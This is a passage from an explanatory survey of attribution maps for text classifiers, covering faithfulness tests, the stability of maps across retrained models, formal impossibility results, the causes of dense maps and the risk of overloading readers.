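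The readable models replace ordinary feed-forward units with units that each combine two detectors, A and B, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. One unit computes A × B, so it responds when both detectors are active. Another computes A × (1 − B), so it responds when A is active and B is not. Training pushes the detectors' outputs towards 0 or 1 and favours detectors that are mostly off. The extra constraint penalises detectors that are active at the same time, which discourages many near-copies of one detector.

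In the most constrained model, three components contributed most to "than". A feed-forward unit that responds to words such as "longer" and "more" added 2.9, an attention head that attended to "bigger" added 2.9, and a unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker" added 1.9. Attention weights link the head's contribution to a word in the prompt, but the feed-forward contributions have no such link because those units work on a vector that already mixes several words.

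Oskin reports that many neurons in the ordinary model could be named too, and that the readable models' advantage was having fewer contributors. This advantage held only for some predictions. After "They will never", for example, the constrained model's next word depended on hundreds of components. All the models were small, at 125 million parameters, and he trained each one only once.

The models were also language models predicting the next word, and Oskin did not test them as classifiers. The same calculation would work for the label's token in a prompted classifier. But component explanations can be at least as dense as token maps. If a label such as "positive" depended on as many components as "than" did in the ordinary model, the explanation of an eight-token review would have more than a thousand entries.

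## Testing whether a map is faithful

A test of faithfulness has to involve the classifier. Comparing a map with the words that people marked as reasons for the label measures plausibility, because those people never saw the classifier work and their marks show what would persuade a reader. Pham and colleagues give the usual defence of this comparison, that a classifier which predicts human labels well should rely on the words people find indicative. The defence fails when the classifier has learned a shortcut, which is when a developer needs a faithful map. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the rest of a text if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful map of such a review highlights the rating, so it doesn't match the marks of people who chose words such as "dull".

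### Removing and keeping the top tokens

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the class falls when the tester removes the tokens a map ranks highest. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester keeps only those tokens.

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without T)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(T alone)

A good map has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero, though some researchers rescale sufficiency so that higher is better. A deletion curve plots the probability as the tester removes tokens one by one in the order the map ranks them. A better map makes the curve fall faster.

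Suppose two maps of the review "Dull plot, superb acting." highlight the same three tokens for the class "positive" but rank them differently. The classifier gives the full review a 0.85 probability of being positive; the other probabilities are invented.

| | Map A: superb, acting, plot | Map B: acting, plot, superb |
|---|---|---|
| Top token removed | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Top two removed | 0.25 | 0.77 |
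| Top three removed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the top token kept | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top token | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Sufficiency of the top token | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Average of the three deletions | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The maps look equally good when the tester removes three tokens, so the result depends on the number removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) therefore averages both measures over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes instead. Removing "superb" then counts as a success because 0.35 is below 0.5, but a fall from 0.85 to 0.55 would not count.

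A faithful map can have low comprehensiveness, because the remaining words may support the label as well as the removed ones did. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that sufficiency captures the effect of the words left out, and that a high or low value means little on its own. In the sample review, keeping only "superb" also removes "dull", which had been lowering the probability. Both measures are better for comparing maps of one classifier than for grading a single map.

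Faithfulness tests have to remove words in some way, as do many attribution methods, so a test can favour methods that remove words the same way it does. Pham and colleagues compared leave-one-out, which deletes a word, with input marginalisation, which replaces it with BERT's suggestions. They removed up to 20% of each text and measured the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. On SST-2, leave-one-out scored better when the test deleted words (0.424 against 0.473), and input marginalisation scored better when the test replaced them using BERT (0.492 against 0.507). The ranking also reversed between the two tests on sentence pairs. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

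One remedy is to delete the top-ranked words from all the training texts, train a new classifier on what is left, and measure how much accuracy falls. The new classifier is trained on texts with gaps, so they are no longer unfamiliar input. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell to 74.6% when leave-one-out ranked the words and 76.2% when input marginalisation did, a small but statistically significant advantage for leave-one-out. The other comparisons showed no significant difference. But retraining tests whether the deleted words were informative about the label, and the original classifier may have used other words.

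### How density enters the tests

Deletion curves use only how the scores rank the tokens, while soft-perturbation tests also use the size of the scores. To measure soft sufficiency, the tester scales the scores to between 0 and 1, keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. Soft sufficiency is higher when the output stays close to the original. To measure soft comprehensiveness, the tester instead removes each token with that probability, and a larger change in the output gives a higher result.

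*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026), which presents Grad-ELLM, shows that these tests favour dense maps. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, so a map with a higher average score keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a map of random numbers kept 80 words on average and Grad-ELLM kept 62, while the gradient methods kept about 18 to 21. Grad-ELLM had the best soft sufficiency, at 0.138, and the random map came second, at 0.132. None of the other six methods scored above 0.089.

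To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score s to a power α, chosen so that all maps keep the same share π of the text on average.

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α) / n = π

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep 1.11 of four tokens on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep 1.7 tokens on average and leave the order of importance unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. Higher is better throughout.

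| Map | Sufficiency, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

Huang and Chan call some maps "dense but unselective", meaning that they spread weight widely without separating informative tokens from the rest. Their example is the random map, which has the most uniform scores but does poorly on the corrected tests. They conclude that these tests do not reward density alone.

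That holds for sufficiency, where the random map came last on both models, but is much less clear for comprehensiveness. On Mistral, the random map tied with integrated gradients and beat gradient times input, and on SST-2 it had the highest score of all nine methods. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, BoolQ, whose scores are several times larger than the other datasets' scores and dominate the average. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention 0.57.

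In the SST-2 curves for Llama, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the maps put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the result offers little support for showing readers only the top few words.

A dense map can also do worse in tests that use only the ranking of words, because a little noise changes the order of nearly equal scores. Huang and Chan blame this for Grad-ELLM's weaker results in such tests. They compared the method's usual dense form with a sparser form that keeps the softmax. On Llama, the sparser form did better in both the word deletion test (0.284 against 0.269, where higher is better) and the insertion test (0.158 against 0.175, where lower is better). On Mistral, the two forms scored almost the same.

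Researchers also need a control when they compare different kinds of explanation. The top five spans of a text contain more words than its top five tokens, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* fixes the number of distinct tokens that each kind may change.

### Planted shortcuts

None of these tests has a known right answer. Bastings and colleagues, in their comparison of ways to reduce a gradient to one score, created a known answer by planting invented tokens that determined the label. In the versions that needed two tokens, they also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so that a single invented token did not indicate the label.

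Each map received two scores, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top one or two tokens, depending on the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go to find all the planted tokens. Maps with similar precision can have different mean ranks. For an LSTM trained on toxic comments, the L2 norm and the mean of the gradient had precision of 0.56 and 0.60 on ordered pairs, but mean ranks of 13 and 21. The mean often ranked one token of the pair near the top and the other far down the list.

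For BERT, LIME with 3,000 masked texts found at least 98% of the single planted tokens, but only 59% to 88% of the tokens in two-token shortcuts. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, it found 29% of the single tokens on SST-2 and 59% on IMDB, compared with 71% and 99% with a baseline of mask tokens. But Aghababaei and colleagues had found that mask tokens were the worst of four baselines for their RoBERTa model, so a developer can't assume that the best baseline for one model and test is the best for another.

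Testing with a planted shortcut gives the strongest available evidence that a method can find a decisive word. It gives weaker evidence about how the method performs on ordinary reviews, where many words may each contribute a little, because a method that finds one decisive word may still divide credit badly among twenty. Bastings and colleagues also took all their results from a single training run.

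*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests attribution methods on data in which no word or position indicates the class. If a method consistently favours certain words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are hard to interpret on such data because there is no particular evidence to remove or keep.

### Retraining the same classifier

Another group of tests changes the classifier and keeps the text the same. Zafar and colleagues trained two copies of each model that differed only in their random starting weights. On IMDB, the two BERT copies gave the same label to 98% of the texts. The researchers then measured the overlap between the top 25% of tokens in each copy's SHAP map, dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. For example, two sets of four tokens with two in common score 2/6, or 0.33.

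The two BERT copies never fully agreed on the top 25% of tokens, but they fully agreed on the top 25% of sentences in 53% of cases. This contrast exaggerates how much more consistent the sentence rankings are, because full agreement is easier with fewer items. An average IMDB review has 232 words and 10 sentences, so the maps would have to match on about 58 words but only two or three sentences. Two maps that each picked two of ten sentences at random would match 1 time in 45.

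Median overlap is a fairer comparison. The table shows the median advantage of sentences over tokens in percentage points, so a negative number means tokens were more stable.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical abstracts | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia articles | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Token scores were more stable than sentence scores on the Wikipedia data, where the task was to recognise promotional articles. Those articles average 117 sentences, so the top quarter holds about 29, and sentences no longer have the advantage of being few. On the shorter texts, part of the advantage of sent scores comes from SHAP's random sampling, which makes token maps vary even between runs on the same model. But integrated gradients involves no sampling, and its sentence scores were also more stable than its token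 scores in seven of the eight IMDB and medical comparisons.

Zafar and colleagues also compared a trained model with a copy whose final layers they had reset to random weights. A good map should change between the two. With BERT on IMDB, the two models' maps shared no top sentences in 49% of cases and no top tokens in 8%. These percentages again can't be compared directly, because the numbers of items differ too much. Two random choices of two sentences from ten have no overlap 62% of the time, while two random choices of 58 words from 232 almost always share some. With integrated gradients, the result reversed, and token maps did better in 10 of 12 settings.

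Sentence maps can be stable, but they are less precise than token maps at identifying the text behind a label. Zafar and colleagues removed text from IMDB reviews in order of SHAP score until BERT's label changed. They had to remove 15% of the text using token scores and 61% using sentence scores.

Bogaert and colleagues studied the effect of training randomness on a larger scale by fine-tuning CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 200 times to tell opinion articles from news. Only the random seed differed between runs. It determined the classification layer's starting weights, the order of the training texts, and which neurons were switched off at each training step. They selected the 100 models with the closest accuracies, which ranged from 95.0% to 95.7% and did not differ significantly.

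Bogaert and colleagues computed maps for these models with relevance propagation. The maps agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.13 on one news text of about 50 tokens and 0.38 on another. Across the 100 models, every token in both texts received some weight. For a third news article, one model's map highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while another highlighted the political parties, the government and the European Union. All the models in that example classified the article correctly. The correlations come from only two texts, but they are low enough that a single map looks like an arbitrary account of why an article reads as news.

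Two classifiers can reach the same label in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different maps, so a difference between maps does not show that they are unfaithful. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictions often had different attributions, especially when one model was tree-based and the other linear. Zafar and colleagues treat low overlap between the maps of two trained copies of a classifier as a fault of the map, but nobody can tell whether it is one without knowing how each copy works.

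*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" tend to appear in the same reviews, and retraining produces one classifier that relies more on "superb" and an equally good one that relies more on "wonderful". A faithful ranking must put a different word first for each classifier, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to rank the words equally, and then the ranking no longer orders every pair. The computer-checked proof concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, so it does not directly cover maps of single texts. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes rankings stable, but the average describes the group, not the classifier in use.

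### When methods disagree

Different methods also disagree about the same model and text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In the film review where "eastwood" scored highest under the L2 norm and lowest under the dot product, LIME also ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle.

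One reading is that some of the methods are wrong. The planted shortcuts support this, because every method was tested on the same classifier with the same known answer. For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient found far more of the planted tokens than its mean did. KernelSHAP with too few masks also can't be right every time, since its maps contradict each other from run to run.

The other explanation is that the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline to use, what path to follow from it, which altered inputs to test, and what quantity to pass back through the network. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values gave different scores to the redundant words "excellent" and "superb", and both methods correctly computed what they were defined to measure.

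Once a developer has fixed a question, such as "which token decides the label?", a method can identify the wrong token, and many did on BERT. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually a badly posed question, which is too generous to the methods as a general rule. Two methods may disagree because they measure different things or because at least one is wrong, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. To find out, the developer has to write down what each score is supposed to measure and test that quantity directly.

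Several attribution methods can share a flaw, so agreement between them doesn't prove that a map is faithful. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods. The methods agreed more on clearly defined diagnostic categories and much less where the classifier was uncertain. Agreement may therefore partly reflect how clear-cut a text is, because even quite different methods can find the same few strong words when those words decide the label.

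### Formal limits

Some questions can't be answered from a method's scores, even when the method computes them perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

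A score that satisfies completeness may not show how the model behaves near the input. If the model has only one input feature, completeness alone fixes that feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The output may rise steadily between them. It may also reach 1 halfway and stay flat, as in the saturation example, or climb to 2 and be falling by the time it reaches the input. The score is 1 in all three cases, but a small increase in the input would raise the output in the first, leave it unchanged in the second and lower it in the third.

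Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the input, they construct a model that has both, provided that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and the class of models is rich enough to include certain simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks generally are. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether the output would rise or fall. In the notation of statistical tests:

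true negative rate ≤ 1 − true positive rate

A coin flip already reaches this bound. The rates are worst cases over all the models considered, so a score can still be informative about a particular trained classifier. But in experiments with neural networks on tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when the changes to the input are small enough, because the gradient measures the slope at the input itself. On simple tables, gradients and LIME sometimes did better than the complete methods, but on images every method was close to guessing.

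SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe this theorem as a proof that the two cannot coexist. The theorem also doesn't show that the scores are false. A score of +2.3 for "superb" can be a correct share of the difference in the classifier's output between the review and an all-mask text, even if a reader can't tell from it how the output would change if the reviewer had written "good".

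The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, but Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Replacing a word with others from the vocabulary fits that description better than deleting it. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, a developer who suspects that a film classifier reacts to actors' names can swap the names in several hundred reviews and count how often the label changes.

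## Why weights spread over many tokens

A map's density is how widely its total weight spreads over the tokens, and it can depend heavily on the method. In Huang and Chan's soft-perturbation test, where denser maps keep more words, Grad-ELLM kept 62 words per IMDB review and raw attention kept 17. Value zeroing, which blanks out one token's vectors at a time and measures the effect, kept 8. The model and reviews were the same each time, so the whole difference came from the methods and how they scale their scores.

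### Three ways to measure density

To measure density, first convert each score into a share of the map's total absolute weight.

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

In the map of "Dull plot, superb acting.", the absolute scores add up to 4.0, so "superb" has a share of 0.575, "dull" 0.275 and "acting" 0.1.

The simplest measure of density is the fraction of tokens that reach a threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) counts tokens that score at least 0.1 in absolute value. If we apply that cutoff to the shares, three of the sample review's six tokens pass. But at most ten tokens can each hold a tenth of the total, so a 200-token text with equal weights gets a density of zero even though it is as dense as possible.

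The effective number of tokens needs no threshold.

N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) uses this entropy to measure a map's complexity. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is exactly 4 for four equal weights. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94, so their effective number is about 2.6. The sample review's effective number is about 3.0.

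Neither measure accounts for where the tokens are. To include position, we can count the runs of highlighted tokens, meaning unbroken stretches above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the sample review has two runs, "dull" and "superb acting".

| Weights in text order | Share at 0.1 or more | Share at 0.2 or more | Effective number | Runs at 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 25% | 2.6 | 1 |
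| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 3.3 | 2 |

The first two maps match at the lower threshold but have different effective numbers. The last two differ only in their number of runs. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy may not match what people mean by complexity. One reason to agree is that entropy doesn't depend on word order.

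The measures can disagree just as much on real maps. Berman and colleagues trained a network to produce masks for DNA sequences of 250 tokens. About 67% of the mask values were above 0.5, which makes the masks dense, but those values formed only 3.35 runs per sequence on average. The average run was 51 tokens long, about a fifth of the sequence, so three such runs cover well over half of it. Berman and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign that only a small portion of most sequences is important.

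### Evidence throughout the text

Some labels depend on evidence from many parts of a text. In medical coding, which assigns standard codes to patient records, *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* (2025) looks for every passage that supports a code. A classifier that uses all of these passages should have a dense map. Suppose a linear classifier adds 0.05 to the class score for each of 40 words. A correct map gives each word 0.05 and has an effective number of 40. The map is dense because the model uses all 40 words equally, and any sparser map would misstate their contributions.

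Measures that reward sparse maps penalise a map whose weights spread over many tokens. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes the same problem in remote sensing images, where an accurate map gets a poor complexity score if its relevance is evenly spread.

A classifier may not use all the evidence in a text. It could assign a diabetes code from the word "insulin" alone, even if a dozen other passages supported that code. *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles* relies on passages that people marked as evidence, because the features behind a text classifier's predictions are unknown.

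### Redundant and correlated words

Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a review contains any of ten words of praise and 0 otherwise, and one review contains all ten. Shapley values, which average a word's effect over all possible orders of adding the words, give each word of praise 0.1. The effective number of tokens is 10, although any one of those words would have been enough for the classifier to return 1.

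The model is redundant, but the equal split comes from the attribution method. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) concludes from the case of two identical contributors that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example with unequal contributors. It has three variables, each after the first equal to the previous one plus noise, and the outcome depends directly only on the third. The first variable adds nothing once the others are known, but it adds information when it comes first in the order, so its Shapley value, averaged over all six orders, is ⅓ out of a total of 3.

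A word can get credit even when the classifier ignores it, depending on how the Shapley value calculation treats absent words. Sarpong and Commey list several methods. One averages the classifier's output over replacements drawn from a reference distribution, regardless of the words still present. Another averages it over the words likely to appear given those still present. The two methods agree only when the words are statistically independent.

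Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a review contains "superb" and 0 otherwise, and "superb" appears in half of all reviews but in 70% of those that mention "acting". If the attribution method chooses replacements for missing words based on the words still present, adding "acting" to an empty text raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.7, while adding it after "superb" changes nothing. The Shapley value of "acting" is the average of 0.2 and 0, or 0.1, although the classifier never uses the word. "Superb" gets 0.4. The weight on "acting" comes entirely from the method, since it would be 0 if the replacements were drawn without regard to the words still present.

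### Effects that belong to no single token

Completeness requires the token scores to add up to the whole change in the class score, including effects that no single token produced. Suppose a spam filter adds 0.6 to the class score for any message of at least 30 words. In a message of exactly 30 words, Shapley values give each word 0.02 for this effect. The filter does use length, but a token map can only show this as a faint tint on every word.

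*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) cites an argument that forcing the scores to add up to the prediction misrepresents how features interact. The paper instead proposes that each token's scores add up to zero across all the classes. The tokens' scores for any one class then don't have to add up to a particular total.

Attribution that belongs to no particular word can also collect on a single token. *ADAG* (2026) traced neuron activations in Llama-3.1-8B back to the input and found that, in later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-text marker. It suggests a link with attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever the text is about, and leaves the marker out of its results. Excluding such a marker can make a map much denser. If the marker has a share of 0.6 and eight words have 0.05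 each, the effective number of tokens is 4.5 with the marker and 8 without it.

Relevance propagation lets the user give up some completeness for a sparser map. When the method divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs, it adds a small constant ε to the denominator. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) explains that a larger ε absorbs relevance where the inputs are weak or contradict each other. For example, suppose two neurons each have a relevance of 1, and their inputs add up to 4 and 0.25 respectively. With ε near zero, both pass on nearly all their relevance. With ε = 1, the first passes on 4/5 = 0.8 and the second 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The larger ε makes the map favour the first neuron's inputs, although the classifier hasn't changed.

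### Noise, averaging and length

When a method estimates scores from random masks, the estimates are noisy, so words that don't affect the prediction rarely score exactly zero. This noise made the KernelSHAP maps that Yang and colleagues compared differ from run to run. It also makes maps denser, because density measures use absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel.

Suppose two words in a 100-word review each have a true score of 1 and the rest have 0. If noise gives each of the other 98 words a score of +0.02 or −0.02, those words hold about half of the total absolute weight, and the effective number of words rises from 2 to 27. In a ten-word text, the same noise on the other eight words would raise it only to 2.9. A longer text therefore has a denser map, even when the decision depends on just two words in both texts.

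LIME can leave some weight on irrelevant words even without noise, and using more masked texts would not remove it. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the scores that LIME approaches as the number of masked texts grows. If the classifier only checks for one word, that word gets 1 and all others get 0. If it requires several words together, the remaining words can get small scores, at most of the order of 1/d, where d is the number of distinct words in the text.

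Mardaoui and Garreau also derive how many masked texts are enough to bring LIME close to its final scores. This number grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words, so doubling d multiplies it by 512. This is a worst-case guarantee, but in their experiments on reviews with about 30 distinct words, LIME's results matched the theory well with its default of 5,000 masked texts.

Averaging several maps reduces noise but can spread the weight over more features. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one map scores two features −1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Each map has an effective number of 1, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has an effective number of 2. They propose a way to combine maps so that the result never has more entropy than any of the originals. But entropy is calculated from the scores alone, so reducing it doesn't make the map a more accurate account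 of what the classifier did.

To compare texts of different lengths, *DocXEval* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of features. Ten equal weights and 200 equal weights then both score 1. This is useful for comparing methods, but the score doesn't show that a reader has 20 times as many tokens to look at in the second map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead cuts the lists of scores for a text to the same length before comparing their complexity.

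The same dense map can look blank or full depending on how software scales the colours. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divided each score by the total for the text. The scores were often spread so evenly that the highlights were invisible, so its web tool also lets users rescale them. If 100 tokens have equal weight, dividing by the total gives each token 1% colour strength, while dividing by the largest score gives every token full colour.

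### When the darkest word opposes the label

Suppose one word in a review scores −0.8 for the class "positive" and twenty others score +0.05 each. The total is −0.8 + 1.0 = +0.2. If the class score at the baseline is 0 and the classifier chooses "positive" for any score above 0, it labels the review "positive" even though the darkest word on the map counted against that label.

On a display that scales colours by the largest score, the negative word is full blue and each of the twenty supporting words is red at only 6% strength. A filter that hides scores with an absolute value below 0.5 would leave only the word that opposed the label, and one that shows only positive scores above 0.5 would leave no words.

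Berman and colleagues object that many small values can outweigh one large value of the opposite sign and so obscure what was important. This is a fair criticism of the display, but if the scores are correct, the small contributions did outweigh the large one, and a map without them would not explain the decision.

### A complaint based on one DNA sequence

In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Berman and colleagues complain more broadly that existing methods either pick out scattered tokens or give many tokens a little weight. Their evidence is a LIME map of one DNA sequence that the classifier had assigned to the correct phylum. They show the map with all its scores, with only the positive scores, and with only scores above 0.5. They found it unclear which green stretches mattered most and thought the red ones added confusion. The tokens scoring above 0.5 were still far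 apart.

These are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not test the map on readers. Their complaint also covers SHAP, but they show no SHAP map because they found its software too difficult to use with their model. They don't say how many masked sequences LIME used, so some of the scatter could be sampling noise. One sequence isn't enough to tell how often the problem occurs, and DNA letters are harder to take in than a film review, however they are coloured.

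Their explanation for the scatter also weakens the complaint. They say transformers focus on connections across the whole input, so important tokens may be far apart. If this classifier used distant tokens, a scattered map is accurate, and a map that highlighted a few long stretches would omit some of those tokens or include others that didn't matter.

### Is a dense map wrong?

A reader can't tell from the scores alone whether a dense map is accurate. Suppose one classifier returns 1 if a review contains any of ten words of praise, and another adds 0.1 for each of those words. For a review with all ten, both give a class score of 1, and Shapley values assign 0.1 to each word in both cases. If only one of the words is kept, the first classifier still returns 1, but the second returns 0.1. Only the second classifier's decision is diffuse, in the sense that it needs all ten words.

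Effective complexity can distinguish these cases because computing it involves running the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes it as the smallest number of features that must stay in place to keep the expected loss, a measure of the model's error, within a chosen tolerance. With a small tolerance, effective complexity is 1 for the first classifier and 10 for the second.

A developer can check a dense map by removing all the low-weight tokens together. If the class score falls by about the sum of their weights, the tokens do contribute jointly. If the score hardly changes, the classifier didn't need them, and their weights may come from noise or from credit shared with the remaining tokens. Removing them one at a time would miss this difference, because each token has little effect alone in either case.

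For ordinary film reviews, the evidence suggests that some of the spread is real. Zafar and colleagues had to remove 15% of the text from IMDB reviews before BERT's label changed, which is about 35 words in a review of average length. Sampling noise probably inflated that number by moving some unimportant words up the ranking, and redundancy may have inflated it further, so the result doesn't mean that BERT needed all 35 words.

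## Information overload and misreading

Even an accurate dense map may contain more than a reader can use. The argument that dense maps overload their readers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attribution maps spread their weight over many tokens.
2. Readers try to use all the weights.
3. Readers can process only a limited amount of information at once.
4. Therefore, readers make worse decisions with a dense map than with a sparse one.

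The claim about limited capacity goes back at least to 1956, when the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a familiar group, so a reader might remember "never fails to impress" as one item instead of four. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite Miller in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites classic work in which people's judgement got worse when they had to evaluate too many options or attributes.

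The claim that readers try to use all the weights is less certain. At one second per word, checking every weight in an average IMDB review of 232 words would take nearly four minutes. A reader who looks only at the five darkest words isn't overloaded by the other 227, but may miss many words with small weights that together determined the label.

A dense map can contain more information than a sparse one, so whether it causes overload depends on the person reading it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains software to make decisions from explanations, and notes that the software may do better with complex explanations where a person would do worse. Its user study limited the data to two features to avoid overloading participants.

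### Four problems and how to detect them

A reader can do badly with a map for reasons other than overload.

| Problem | Example with a film review | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The reader loses track of which words supported which label | Performance falls as the number of weights rises |
| Distraction | The reader looks at coloured adjectives and misses a sarcastic ending | Pointing out the ending restores performance |
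| Over-reliance | The reader accepts a wrong label because it comes with an explanation | The reader agrees with the model when it is wrong |
| Misreading | The reader thinks a long word mattered more than its colour indicates | The reader's rating of a word departs from its score |

Simulation tests, in which a person predicts the model's output, can reveal overload and misreading but not over-reliance, because the correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong.

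Decision accuracy compares the person's decision with the truth, so all four problems can lower it. High accuracy can still hide over-reliance. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and a reader accepts every label, the reader is 90% accurate but has caught none of the ten errors. Researchers therefore need to count separately how often people correct the model's mistakes.

Reading time shows how long a map takes to use, but not whether the reader understood it. A slow reader may be struggling or just careful, and a fast one may have understood the map or given up on it.

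On NASA-TLX, the standard workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cautions that it measures perceived workload and does not fully measure what happens in people's minds during a task.

A low workload rating can also accompany over-reliance. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loans, most of them with help from an AI. When the AI's stated confidence was high, people agreed with it more often and rated the task as easier, which is a problem if its answer is wrong.

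Overload can lead to over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that studies usually count four variables as low complexity, eight as medium and twelve as high. It cites findings that people depend more on an AI as complexity increases, because they want to reduce their mental workload. A reader's failure to correct the model's errors therefore doesn't show whether they had too much information or trusted the model too much.

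### The apartment-price experiments

The best-known evidence for overload comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018, later revised). In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

Some participants saw a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others saw one that used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and half saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model, not from the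 quality of its predictions.

After practising on ten apartments, participants in the first experiment judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and overestimated the price.

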